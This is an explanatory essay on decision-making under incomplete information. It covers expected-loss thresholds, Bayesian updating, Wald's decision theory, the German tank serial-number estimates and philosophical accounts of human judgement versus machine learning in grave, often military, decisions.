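# Human judgement and automated decision systems under incomplete information

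## Deciding when information is missing

A decision under incomplete information is one made without knowing some fact that the right choice depends on. The fact may be physical, such as whether a radar echo comes from a missile or a flock of birds, or something that another party knows or intends. Doctors, lenders and military commanders make such decisions daily, and mathematicians have had a general theory of them since the mid-twentieth century. More recently, organisations have handed part of the work to machine learning systems, which are programs that learn from past examples how to classify or score new cases.

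Some of these choices have grave consequences and must be made before all the facts are known. Does such a choice need a decider that takes into account its own possible error? If so, can a machine learning system be that kind of decider, and are people? The question about people matters just as much, because a machine's failure on this test is no reason to prefer a human who would fail it too. To take possible error into account, a decider must let the chance of error change what it does, as well as admit that it might be wrong. For example, it might check, wait, choose an action it can undo, or pass the case on.

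An automated decision system is a rule, formula or trained model whose output settles a case without a person deciding it. A decision support system only advises a person, who formally makes the decision. People who choose decision support usually hope to preserve human judgement. Definitions of judgement differ, but it is roughly the ability to decide a particular case by weighing evidence and stakes where no rule settles it.

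### Acts, states and losses

Decision theory describes a choice by listing the acts available to the decision-maker and the possible states of the world. Each state has a probability, and each combination of act and state has a loss, a number for how bad the outcome would be. The expected loss of an act is its average loss over the states, weighted by their probabilities. The standard advice is to choose the act with the lowest expected loss.

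DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, apply a version of this scheme to a fighter pilot hunting surface-to-air missiles. The pilot can attack from long range or go in close. Each option has four possible results, because she may or may not destroy the missile and may or may not survive. Someone has to estimate how likely each result is under each option, then value the results in a common unit. A commander might assign 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and minus 500 to losing a fighter. If those values reflect the commander's preferences, destroying one carrier without losing a fighter is as good as destroying two carriers and losing two fighters, since both total 1,000 points.

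DeWees and two fellow officers would leave the alternatives, results and probabilities mostly to machines and reserve the values for people, because people judge probability by the examples that come easily to mind and neglect how often something has actually happened. They report no trial of this arrangement. They add that a commander can enter the values in advance so that the system can act at machine speed when it must. The system is then no longer decision support, because no person decides the individual case. The officers hold that responsibility stays with the commander whose values the system applies. That may well be right, but it leaves open who could notice, at the moment of the attack, that a probability is wrong.

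### The threshold rule

Take the simplest case, with two states (a threat is there or it is not) and two acts (respond or do nothing). A false alarm is a response to a threat that is not there, and a miss is a failure to respond to one that is. Let p be the probability of the threat, F the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss, and let a correct choice cost nothing. Responding goes wrong only when there is no threat, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. Doing nothing goes wrong only when there is one, so its expected loss is p × M. Responding is therefore the better act when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M. Collecting the terms in p gives F < p × (F + M), or

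p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is one half, and the decision follows the likelier state. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is one tenth. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can therefore be right to act as if one state held when the other is more probable. His example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. He assumes that approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance, catching a fraud is worth $20, and an honest payment earns 2% of its value. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%.

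*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) traces an older form of the rule to Angstrom in 1922 and to Thompson and Brier in 1955. This form counts the cost of responding whether or not the threat is real. In medical treatment, for example, the patient pays for the drug and bears its side effects even when the diagnosis was correct. If C is the cost of responding and L is the loss from a miss, one should respond when p exceeds C/L. The two versions differ only in how they count the cost of responding, but anyone who writes down losses has to use one version consistently.

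The data do not determine the ratio of the losses. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which proposes automating part of the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors, applies the same threshold to the choice between leaving a kidney in the ordinary sequence of offers and routing it outside. For its main results, the paper treats wrongly taking a kidney out of the sequence as half as bad as wrongly leaving one in, so a kidney stays in sequence only if the estimated probability that it belongs there is at least two thirds. The paper also reports results for six other ratios, from 0.1 to 9, which move the threshold from 91% down to 10% and so produce very different policies from the same model estimates.

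The rule also depends on an accurate probability. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a screening example in which a missed disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at one third. Patients whose true risk is 40% should therefore be treated as ill. An overconfident model, one that pushes its estimates too far towards 0 or 1, puts their risk at 23%. This is below the threshold, so the rule treats them as healthy, even though the threshold correctly reflects the losses.

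### An invented alarm

This example and its figures are invented. A warning system checks at regular intervals whether a missile attack is under way. There is an attack at one check in 10,000. This is the base rate, the frequency of an event before considering any evidence about the particular case. The sensor gives an alarm 99% of the time when there is an attack and 0.1% of the time when there is none. If the alarm sounds, how likely is an attack?

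Most people's first answer is something near 99%, and it is far too high. Imagine ten million checks. A thousand of them fall during an attack, and the sensor catches 990. The other 9,999,000 are quiet, and on one in a thousand of those, 9,999 in all, the sensor gives a false alarm. That makes 10,989 alarms, of which 990 are real, or about 9%. Bayes' rule is this same count written with probabilities:

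P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.090.

An alarm is 990 times as likely during an attack as at a quiet moment, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, from about 1:10,000 to about 1:10. The alarm is excellent evidence, but an attack is still unlikely because it was so improbable beforehand. Real warning systems have also given false alarms of attack.

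Now suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 100 and a miss a loss of 1,000. The threshold is 100/1,100, or 9.09%, and the probability of an attack is 9.01%. The rule favours doing nothing, but only slightly, since responding has an expected loss of 91.0 and doing nothing one of 90.1. More thought about these figures won't produce a good decision, because both acts have a high expected loss. Whatever the two losses are, the expected loss of the better act is greatest at the threshold, so a decider whose probability falls there has the most to gain from finding out more.

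The probability of an attack after an alarm depends as much on the base rate as on the sensor. Suppose that a diplomatic crisis makes an attack ten times as likely, raising the base rate to one in 1,000. The same alarm from the same sensor now means a 50% chance of attack, and the case for responding is overwhelming. At a base rate of one in 100,000, the same alarm means a 1% chance. Elkan proves the general formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, assuming that attacks and quiet moments each look as they did before. The formula matters for trained models because engineers often train them on examples in which a rare event is artificially common. After the alarm in this example, a model trained on equal numbers of attacks and quiet moments would put the chance of attack at 99.9%, which is correct for its training set. Correcting for the true base rate of one in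 10,000 brings that figure back to the earlier 9%.

### A second sensor and the price of waiting

Suppose that, after the alarm sounds, the decider can consult a second sensor of the same quality whose errors are independent of the first's, given whether there is an attack. The 9% becomes the new base rate. If the second sensor also gives an alarm, the chance of an attack rises to 99%, and the decider should respond. If it gives no alarm, the chance falls to 0.1%, and the decider should not respond. The second sensor may still give a false alarm (probability 0.91 × 0.001, loss 100) or miss a real attack (probability 0.09 × 0.01, loss 1,000). The expected loss from these two errors is about 1, compared with 90 without the second sensor.

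The difference, about 89 units, is the value of the second reading, which is the most the decider should pay for it. A perfect reading would be worth only one unit more. But information has value only if it can change the decision. If a miss cost a million units instead of a thousand, the threshold for responding would drop to 0.01%. A silent second sensor would still leave the chance of an attack at 0.1%, ten times the threshold, so the decider would respond whatever the sensor showed, and the reading would be worth nothing.

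This result holds only if the sensors are independent. If the second sensor takes its signal from the same faulty component as the first, it gives an alarm exactly when the first does. The chance of an attack stays at 9% and the expected loss stays at 90, but the decider becomes more confident. Partial dependence is more common, and surprisingly harmful. Suppose one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second sensor, while their misses remain independent. Two alarms together then mean about a 49% chance of attack instead of 99%, and the expected loss is 10 instead of 1. Sensors that agree 99 times in 100 on a test range may both be good or may be wrong together, and their agreement alone does not show which.

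Waiting for a second reading takes time, and the delay can add to the loss. Suppose that responding late to a real attack causes a loss of 500, half the loss from not responding at all. Waiting still roughly halves the expected loss, from 90 to 46, because responding and not responding were both such poor choices on the first alarm alone. With higher stakes, responding immediately can be better. If a miss causes a loss of 10,000, the threshold for responding is about 1%, and the first alarm clearly justifies a response, with an expected loss of 91. Waiting is then better only if the delay causes a loss of less than about 918 when the attack is real, which is some 9% of the loss from a miss. The common advice to wait for confirmation when the stakes are high therefore doesn't always hold. Whether to wait depends on the loss from the delay and on whether the confirmation is really separate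 evidence.

### Wald's theory

*Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) put all of this into one theory. It treats a decision as a complete plan, called a decision function, that fixes what to observe first, whether to continue in light of the results, and which final act to take after each possible body of evidence. Wald defines risk as the expected loss from a wrong final act plus the expected cost of the observations, so waiting is part of the decision. In one of his examples, an experimenter takes four measurements, stops if their average is clearly above or below zero, and otherwise takes five more. This takes fewer measurements on average than always taking nine and can be almost as accurate. But where each observation is slow, as in agriculture, Wald notes that taking them one at a time can delay the result until it is almost worthless.

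The risk of a plan depends on the true state, which nobody knows, so ranking plans requires a further principle. A Bayes solution minimises the average risk, weighting each state by its prior probability (the base rate, in the alarm example). A minimax solution minimises the greatest risk across all states. For the invented alarm, with one sensor and losses of 100 and 1,000, the obvious plans compare as follows.

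| Plan | Expected loss if there is an attack | Expected loss if there is none | Average at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 1,000 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Respond to an alarm | 10 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| Always respond | 0 | 100 | 99.99 |

By the Bayes standard, never responding is best by a very small margin, which restates the earlier near-tie. By the minimax standard, responding only to alarms is by far the best of these plans, since its worst case is 10. Wald also allows randomized plans, and responding to every alarm and a random 9% or so of silences lowers the worst case slightly, to 9.1. Nobody would run a warning system that way, because at the actual base rate its average loss is about ninety times that of never responding. Using the minimax rule here amounts to assuming that an attack is 91% likely before any alarm, which Wald calls the least favourable prior distribution.

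Wald thought minimax generally reasonable when the prior probabilities do not exist or the decider does not know them, and he believed this was the usual situation in statistics. The alarm example shows why it matters whether a given case fits that description. A decider who ignores a trustworthy base rate does much worse than necessary, while one who invents a base rate only hides the fact that it is unknown. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) lists another criterion, minimax regret. An act's regret is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of the best act for the true state, and the rule chooses the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the alarm example the best act always has zero loss, so regret equals loss and the two minimax rules give the same answer.

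Wald conceded that when two errors are of completely different kinds, such as when one causes deaths and the other loses money, it may be better not to measure them on a single scale. His theory still applies if the decision-maker instead sets a limit on the probability of the worse error and minimises the probability of the other within that limit.

These rules lead from data straight to an act, without a step at which the decider concludes that a hypothesis is true. In scientific practice, people often judge a hypothesis first and then act on that judgement. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes the common procedure for choosing between an established medical treatment and a new one, which is to test the hypothesis that the two do equally well on average and keep the old treatment unless the trial rejects it. That test does not take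 into account how much harm a wrong choice would do. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Manski argues that a planner who faces it needs values as well as evidence, and can choose well without pretending to know which theory is true.

### Counting German tanks

The probabilities in the alarm example were given. In practice, someone has to estimate them from evidence, and there may be very little of it. During the Second World War, the Allies showed how much can be done with very little evidence when they had to estimate how many tanks Germany was building.

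*An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how agents and prisoners, the ordinary sources of intelligence on German industry, supplied so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find one to support any level of output for a given factory. Analysts chose the figures that seemed reasonable to them, which meant relying on what they already believed. In early 1943, the Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy in London began instead to collect the serial numbers that German manufacturers had stamped on equipment that was later captured.

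The idea is simple enough. Suppose that a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown total N, and that an army captures k of them at random. Call the highest number among them m. The total must be at least m, and probably somewhat more. To see how much more, count the samples. There are C(N, k) ways to draw k tanks from N, and the highest is m in C(m − 1, k − 1) of them, since the others must all come from below m. Averaged over all samples, the highest number is k(N + 1)/(k + 1). Setting this equal to the m actually observed and solving for N gives the estimate

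N ≈ m × (1 + 1/k) − 1,

which Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive in full. Say that four captured tanks have the numbers 18, 45, 73 and 96. The estimate is 96 × 1.25 − 1 = 119. It amounts to adding to the highest number the average gap, here 23 unseen numbers, on the reasonable ground that the gap above the highest is likely to resemble the gaps below it. The method also gives a measure of its own error. If there really are 119 tanks, estimates from four captures will typically be off by about 24. With twenty captures the figure is about 5.

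In practice, German tank chassis carried numbers in separate blocks, and factories often left the top of a block of one hundred unused when a model changed. The analysts discovered this from their sample, in which 42% of Mark II chassis numbers had endings in the lowest quarter of a hundred and only 10% in the highest. They corrected for the unused numbers and checked the result against engine numbers. After the war, the records of Albert Speer's armaments ministry made it possible to compare their estimates with actual production. Ruggles and Brodie give these figures for monthly tank production.

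| Month | Actual output, from German records | Serial-number estimate | Estimate by ordinary intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The statistical estimates are out by 39%, 10% and 4%, while the intelligence estimates are between four and a half and eight times too high. The comparison slightly favours the statisticians, because the intelligence figures date from August 1942, before the serial-number work began. But the accepted figures were no better when the division finished its first tank report. They still put total production to date at about 40,000, when the serial numbers implied at most 14,000. The results for tyres were similar. A July 1944 study using markings from more than 11,000 tyres put output in early 1943 at 175,500 a month. The actual average for that year was 186,100, and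 earlier intelligence estimates were around a million. *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022) calls the assumption of random sampling tenuous for tanks captured in war, and notes that the estimates did well regardless.

In the most striking case, the Allies estimated production of the new Panther tank from two specimens. They had heard rumours of large numbers of Panthers shortly before the Normandy landings. Each rubber tyre on the tanks' wheels carried the number of its mould. For one maker, the highest number was 77 and the average gap between numbers was about 3, so the analysts estimated that there were about 80 moulds. British manufacturers told them how many wheels a mould could produce. After allowing for spare wheels and assuming that the moulds worked at capacity, the analysts estimated that 270 Panthers were made in February 1944. The true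 figure was 276. The calculation had so many steps that such a close match owes something to luck, but the analysts correctly warned that the armies in France would meet far more Panthers than they had expected.

The estimate of V-1 flying bomb production shows what happens when a link in such a chain breaks. The bombs' assembly numbers were too complicated to use, so the analysts worked from components such as fuel controls. The separate component series agreed with one another and pointed to 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. Germany probably completed no more than 6,000, because the factories had run out of sheet metal for the final assembly and the components were piling up. The series shared a fault, so their agreement did not make the estimate more reliable. A larger sample would not have helped, because the analysts could use fuel-control numbers only to estimate how many fuel controls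 there were. This was what Manski calls an identification problem, which remains however large the sample grows, unlike statistical imprecision, which shrinks as data accumulate. The analysts also knew that the Germans were launching far fewer bombs than the estimate implied, but they could not explain the discrepancy during the war.

The division had an even better second source for assault guns, which are guns mounted on tank chassis. Its serial-number estimates fell short of actual production by 71% for 1942 and 62% for 1943, mainly because collectors in the field neglected these vehicles in favour of tanks. Other analysts in the same programme were estimating production of the guns, and their figures reflected the true level. The division knew that its own estimates were doubtful and that the gun figures contradicted them, but it did not adopt the gun figures.

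## What judgement is, and what awareness of error adds to it

People who want humans to keep the final say usually cite judgement as the reason, but they mean different things by the word. A hypothetical case shows the differences. A line of trucks is approaching a bridge at night. An image-recognition system estimates an 80% chance that the convoy is military and a 20% chance that it is civilian. The officer in command can strike now or send a drone for a closer look. The drone needs ten minutes, and by then the trucks may have crossed and scattered.

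### The commander's eye

The Prussian general Clausewitz writes in *On War*, his early nineteenth-century treatise, that three-quarters of the facts on which action in war depends are hidden. To act well anyway, a commander needs coup d'oeil and resolution. Coup d'oeil (French for a glance) is the ability to quickly discover a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or would reach only after long study. Resolution is the courage to act on that truth and answer for it. The officer at the bridge has coup d'oeil if she sees at once, from the spacing of the trucks and from what the enemy needs tonight, that this is a supply column.

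Clausewitz gave three reasons why a rule can't do this for her. Fear, courage and hatred run through everything in war, the enemy reacts to whatever one does, and all the data are uncertain. A theory can only cover classes of cases, so the individual case requires judgement and talent. He compared a good theory to a tutor, who forms a young mind but does not follow the pupil through life. He thought rules work better for fighting a battle than for deciding what use to make of it, and better for a junior officer, who can see most of what matters, than for a commander-in-chief.

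This definition does not require the commander to stay in doubt, since the purpose of resolution is to remove it. Because reports arrive piecemeal and each one shakes the plan, Clausewitz advises keeping to the first opinion in doubtful cases until a clear conviction forces the commander to give it up. This is itself a policy about error, since it assumes that a vivid new impression is more likely to mislead than a considered view. But it can go badly wrong when reports are judged one at a time. Suppose the commander is 90% sure of her first opinion, and three independent reports come in, each three times as likely if she is wrong as if she is right. Any one of them alone would leave her 75% sure, but all three together would leave her only 25% sure. If she weighs each report separately against her original confidence and dismisses it, she will not notice that her opinion is now probably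 wrong. Clausewitz distinguishes such firmness from obstinacy, which resists better judgement out of dislike of being contradicted, but he concedes that the two are often hard to tell apart in actual cases.

### Choosing and reckoning

Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book of that name, explains his distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is computation, which can ultimately be programmed, while choosing is the product of judgement, which can include non-mathematical factors such as emotion. *The Limits of Computation* relates his view that human thought does not reduce to logic to his reflections on ELIZA, an early conversation program he wrote. At the bridge, working out which act has the lower expected loss is deciding. Whether to kill the people in the trucks on an 80% chance is a choice, and Weizenbaum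 would not have left it to a computer because computers lack compassion and wisdom.

Weizenbaum's objection is about what computers ought to do, so making them more accurate does not answer it. But he then needs a way to tell which tasks to withhold from them. Stephen Downes quotes one of his tests, which rules out applications whose side effects are irreversible and not entirely foreseeable. A strike on the convoy fits that description. Weizenbaum thought automatic speech recognition did too, but millions of people now use it every day, so the test may exclude too much.

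The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew the line differently in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He uses "reckoning" for the calculation that computers do, and reserves "judgement" for thought that is committed to the world itself and takes responsibility for getting it right. The 80% figure is a product of reckoning. To judge, the officer must treat it as a claim about real trucks with people in them, give it up if it turns out to be wrong, and care whether it is right. Unlike Clausewitz and Weizenbaum, Smith thus makes awareness of possible error part of judgement. His definition also makes judgement harder to observe, since an officer who cares and one who doesn't may give the same order.

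### Prediction and payoffs

Economists use a much narrower definition. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines prediction as using known information to generate new information, and judgement as working out what each act is worth in each state of the world. Decision theory normally takes these payoffs as given, but the paper assumes that someone has to spend time and effort discovering them. For example, a radiology program might report that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Someone must still work out what a biopsy or doing nothing would be worth in each case.

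At the bridge, the system predicts, and the officer judges how much worse it is to hit civilians than to let a military convoy escape. By the threshold rule, striking is better than doing nothing if hitting civilians is less than four times as bad as letting a military convoy escape.

Agrawal and colleagues study a choice between a safe act with a known payoff and a risky act that turns out well in some states and badly in others. At first the decider does not know which states are which. In an invented example, the safe act is worth 0 and there are two equally likely states. In each state, the risky act either gains 10 or loses 20, which are equally likely as far as the decider knows. A perfect prediction of the state is worth nothing on its own, because the risky act still averages −5 in either state. Judgement on its own is worth 2.5, because one time in four the decider discovers that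 the risky act gains 10 in both states, and takes it. Prediction and judgement together are worth 5, because the decider can take the risky act whenever it gains 10 in the actual state. Each makes the other more useful in this example, and Agrawal and colleagues show that the same is true in their model as long as judgement is not too difficult.

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2020) applies the idea to armies. When the price of a good falls, the things people use with it become more valuable, as butter does when bread gets cheaper. Machine learning lowers the price of prediction, so it should raise the value of good data and clear judgement, which are both scarce in war. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) concludes that greater reliance on AI will make people in war more important. If someone can specify the judgement in advance, a machine can apply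 it to any number of cases; otherwise, each prediction needs a fresh judgement. *Artificial Intelligence in War* sorts military tasks accordingly.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement easy to specify | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Judgement difficult | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

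This thesis is an inference from economics and military history, and it depends on the claim that only people can judge, which Agrawal and colleagues explicitly assume in their model. In an article from Georgia Tech, Lindsay asked when judgement would be automated, or whether parts of it could not be, and left the question open. The economic result also holds only while judgement is not too difficult, and Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement in war notoriously difficult. When data are sparse and aims are disputed, people may judge badly and still do better than machines.

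The definition also leaves out doubts about whether a prediction is reliable. If the image-recognition system learned from photographs taken in another country, doubting its 80% estimate neither fills in missing information about the convoy nor settles what outcomes are worth. In practice, Goldfarb and Lindsay give this work to people too, expecting soldiers to assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable and to notice when a new mission has made them irrelevant. That is sensible, but it extends judgement well beyond specifying payoffs.

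In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) doubts that the two tasks will stay separate. The OODA loop is the military theorist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Goldfarb and Lindsay equate orienting with prediction, but for Boyd it included the experience and traditions through which people make sense of what they observe. Johnson concludes that AI cannot be relied on even to complement commanders in this work. His argument is theoretical, but the bridge example illustrates it. An officer who reads "80% military" on a screen may already have accepted that "military or civilian?" is the right question.

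### Judgement that runs out

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) draw on Aristotle to describe a person of practical wisdom as someone who sees what a situation calls for without applying a rule. One of their examples is a soldier who is a lawful target but is bathing or enjoying the sun. At the bridge, the officer might exercise judgement by stopping because the drivers have climbed down to wash in the river, though no one told her to look out for that. Judgement also includes deciding how far to trust a system whose workings she cannot inspect. Wood and Rebera suggest that an operator can get to know such a system as a handler gets to know an animal.

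Wood and Rebera hold that nobody can codify this sensitivity, because otherwise engineers could have coded it already, and probably would have. This is a weak reason, because a system may be able to learn a skill that nobody can write down as rules. Agrawal and colleagues point out that people recognise familiar faces without being able to explain how, and that machine learning acquired this skill from examples.

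Their more original claim is that judgement is a limited resource. Fatigue, stress and too many decisions use it up, while experience reduces how much each decision uses. They imagine a commander who can cope with the enemy's present movements but expects that a second front would overwhelm her. She might then let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles and drones, to save her judgement for everything else. They argue that she should delegate to such a system only if she would otherwise run out of judgement. A commander who has delegated should therefore end the day with almost none left, because having plenty left would mean she had delegated too much.

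Wood and Rebera mean this rule to keep people from losing their skills, but it relies on hindsight. A commander who sensibly delegates in case a second front opens will have judgement left over if it doesn't. If she instead plans to use up nearly all her judgement, she won't have enough left to handle a surprise. She also needs judgement to estimate how much she has left, so her estimate may be least accurate when she has the least. Wood and Rebera partly address this last problem by having superiors take decisions away from subordinates who are unfit to make them, which works if the superiors are in better condition and know that the subordinates are unfit.

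### Four things to be wrong about

The officer at the bridge can be wrong about the outcome, the probabilities, the model or the goal. Suppose first that the 80% probability of a military convoy is correct, but this convoy is one of the two in ten that are civilian. She is wrong about the outcome, although her estimate allowed for it. Now suppose that on rainy nights only six in ten of the convoys that score 80% are military. She is wrong about the probability, and a different probability can change which decision is right, as it did in the disease-screening example.

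An error in the model is harder to find. The trucks may be military but full of prisoners of war. The system has no category for that possibility, and adjusting the 80% would not add one. The wartime estimate of V-1 production failed in this way. Finally, the goal may be wrong. The convoy may be military and the strike a complete success, but the government had wanted the enemy to withdraw over that bridge.

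These errors need different remedies. The officer can use the drone to correct a mistake about the outcome. Comparing past scores with what the convoys turned out to be exposes bad probabilities. Neither method helps much with the prisoners if everyone involved reports only "military" or "civilian". No sensor can detect a wrong goal, so the officer has to ask someone whether the goal is right.

### Doubt that changes the act

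The chance of such errors is sometimes a reason to act more boldly. For example, an officer who learns that her warning sensors miss half of all attacks should respond to weaker signs than before. Taking possible errors into account is therefore different from caution, which means choosing the act with the mildest worst case, though the two are easy to confuse.

Awareness of error also differs from low confidence and from a modest tone. A forecaster who says 60% about claims that prove true 90% of the time is inaccurate. A confident person can still have good reason to check. If she is 99% sure, a mistake would cost 1,000, and a check that would catch it costs 1, then checking saves 9 on average. An adviser may open every report with "I could be wrong" and still recommend a strike regardless of conditions, in which case his doubt has no effect on his advice.

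This suggests a test for both people and machines, which is to raise the chance of error, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decider's conduct improves. The officer passes if she strikes when the image is clear and sends the drone when rain has spoiled it.

### The argument for human judgement

The case for leaving grave decisions to people can now be set out in steps.

1. When information is missing, a decider will sometimes be wrong in ways that its own picture does not show.
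2. Taking this into account changes the act for the better.
3. Only a decider that grasps the stakes and can doubt its own picture can take it into account.
4. Machine learning systems cannot grasp the stakes or doubt their own picture.

The intended conclusion is that people should make these decisions. It doesn't follow. The four premises imply only that machine learning systems will not take their possible error into account, and they say nothing about whether anyone else will. The argument needs a fifth premise, which its defenders usually leave unstated:

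5. People do in fact take it into account.

This is still not quite enough, because a machine that takes no account of possible error but makes a grave mistake once in a hundred cases does less harm than a thoughtful person who makes an equally grave one once in ten. The fifth premise must therefore be that people take possible error into account well enough to make up for any accuracy they lack relative to the machine.

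The first premise is hard to dispute, given how easily a model can leave out the possibility that matters. The second is true only under some conditions, since a check is not always worth making, as the alarm example showed. Clausewitz adds that doubt can paralyse. He had seen officers who were resolute in junior posts become indecisive after promotion, when they began to see the dangers of a wrong decision. So taking possible error into account improves the act when the decider can do something useful about it and still act in time.

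The fourth premise depends on evidence about how well machine learning systems estimate their own error, and the fifth on evidence about how experts compare with statistical rules and how people treat automated advice. But defenders of human judgement themselves give some reasons to doubt the fifth. If Wood and Rebera are right that judgement runs out, people take their possible error into account only some of the time. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, argues that nobody can rely on AI for judgement, but also warns that AI will not stop people from misreading or politicising intelligence.

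### Does it take understanding?

A simple heating controller with two thermometers can test the third premise. While the thermometers agree, the controller runs the boiler as usual. When they differ by more than two degrees, it shuts the boiler down and rings a bell. It therefore changes what it does when its readings are likely to be wrong, and the change usually prevents harm. If the controller takes possible error into account even though it has no concept of fire, the third premise is false.

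There is a good case that it does. Harm comes from acts, and in Wald's theory the risk of a plan depends only on which acts follow which observations. Two deciders who would respond alike to every possible observation run the same risk in every state, even if one is a heating engineer and the other a circuit. The engineer's understanding was necessary, but she used it when she designed the controller. This is judgement specified in advance, in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. The controller also has the advantage that it never gets tired or used to the bell.

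But the engineer provided for only one kind of fault. If both thermometers hang in the same cold draught, they give the same reading, which is too low, and the boiler overheats the house. A tenant would notice that she was sweating and suspect the thermometers, even though nobody had told her that sweat was evidence about them. The device also cannot detect whether shutting down is safe. Shutting down in spring means a chilly evening, but in a hard frost, with a newborn in the house, it may be the most dangerous thing to do. The careful act depends on the stakes, which change from case to case. This is the best argument for requiring a decider to understand the stakes as well as detect its own faults.

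An engineer could add an outdoor thermometer and a rule for frost, but each addition deals with one problem and leaves the others that nobody has thought of. The example shows that a fixed list of checks will fail when its designers cannot complete it, but not that only a system with understanding can handle problems missing from the list. Trained systems also respond to patterns that nobody listed, and observation can show whether they respond well in unusual circumstances. If a controller dealt correctly with a wide range of unforeseen faults and changing stakes, the family in the house would have no reason to care whether it understood them.

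Understanding would still matter as grounds for trust. Nobody can test a grave, rare decision thousands of times, so people have to rely on a decider in situations unlike any in its record. If a tenant knows what fire does, people can expect her to act sensibly when smoke comes from an unusual place. A controller's long record of ordinary evenings gives much less reason to expect the same of it. But people also have to judge a person's understanding from what she says and does, and someone who has done well on familiar cases may understand less than she appears to.

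Wood and Rebera give another reason for wanting a person in the role. They argue that a machine can take over the role's functions but never its responsibility. They may be right, but this concerns who answers for an act rather than whether the act is good. A commander can answer for a system that decides cases without her, as DeWees and his colleagues propose.

The third premise is therefore too strong. A more defensible version is that when nobody can list the possible errors in advance, a decider must respond well to signs and stakes that nobody listed. Defending the fourth premise then requires showing that machine learning systems fail to do this in unfamiliar cases, regardless of what they understand, and defending the fifth requires showing that people succeed, including when they are tired and short of time.

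## When the model or the goal may be wrong

Minimising expected loss clearly accounts for one of the four ways the officer at the bridge could be wrong, which is a bad outcome that her estimate allowed for. A decider that follows this rule assigns every state a probability, and any probability short of certainty allows that the state may not hold. In the alarm example it even takes a second reading when the first leaves too much doubt. If awareness of error required nothing more, a simple program could have it, and the fourth premise of the argument for human judgement would be false. It is less clear what the rule does in the other three cases, when nobody knows the probabilities, when the list of states leaves out the true one, or when the losses measure the wrong thing.

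### Known and unknown odds

The American economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved "risk" for cases in which people know, by calculation or from statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. An insurer knows roughly how many houses in ten thousand will burn down, even though it doesn't know which ones. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to belong to any such group. A government that wonders whether its neighbour is about to invade has no large set of similar cases from which to calculate the odds. Knight's best example of uncertainty was the exercise of judgement, which for him included forming opinions about future events.

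Knight did not think the distinction always matters in practice. He argued that someone facing a single case turns an opinion into rough odds and then treats the case like any other bet. He also saw that people can doubt their own odds, so the uncertainty they feel depends on both their estimate and how good they think it is.

Decision theory handles doubt about probabilities by averaging over the possibilities. For example, a bent coin might land heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with an equal chance of each. For a single bet on the next toss, it is as good as a fair coin, because its average chance of heads is 50%. If the bettor may toss the coin a few times before choosing a side, the bent coin is much better, because the practice tosses show which side it favours. A decision-maker that minimises expected loss therefore responds to doubt about its probabilities only when it might still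 learn more before choosing.

Many people respond more strongly than that. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) discusses choices in which reasonable people knowingly depart from the theory. In its best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red to one that pays $100 if it is black. But most also prefer a bet that pays $100 if the ball is black or yellow to one that pays $100 if it is red or yellow.

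No single probability for black fits both answers. Call that probability b. Red has a probability of 1/3, so anyone who prefers red to black must think b is less than 1/3. Black or yellow has a probability of 2/3, while red or yellow has a probability of 1 − b. Anyone who prefers black or yellow must think 2/3 is greater than 1 − b, which means b is greater than 1/3. In both choices, people take the bet whose odds they know. Ellsberg insisted that this behaviour is "deliberate and orderly" and follows a definite rule, even though it cannot come from maximising expected value with any set of probabilities. Uncertainty in which the probabilities themselves are unknown is called ambiguity.

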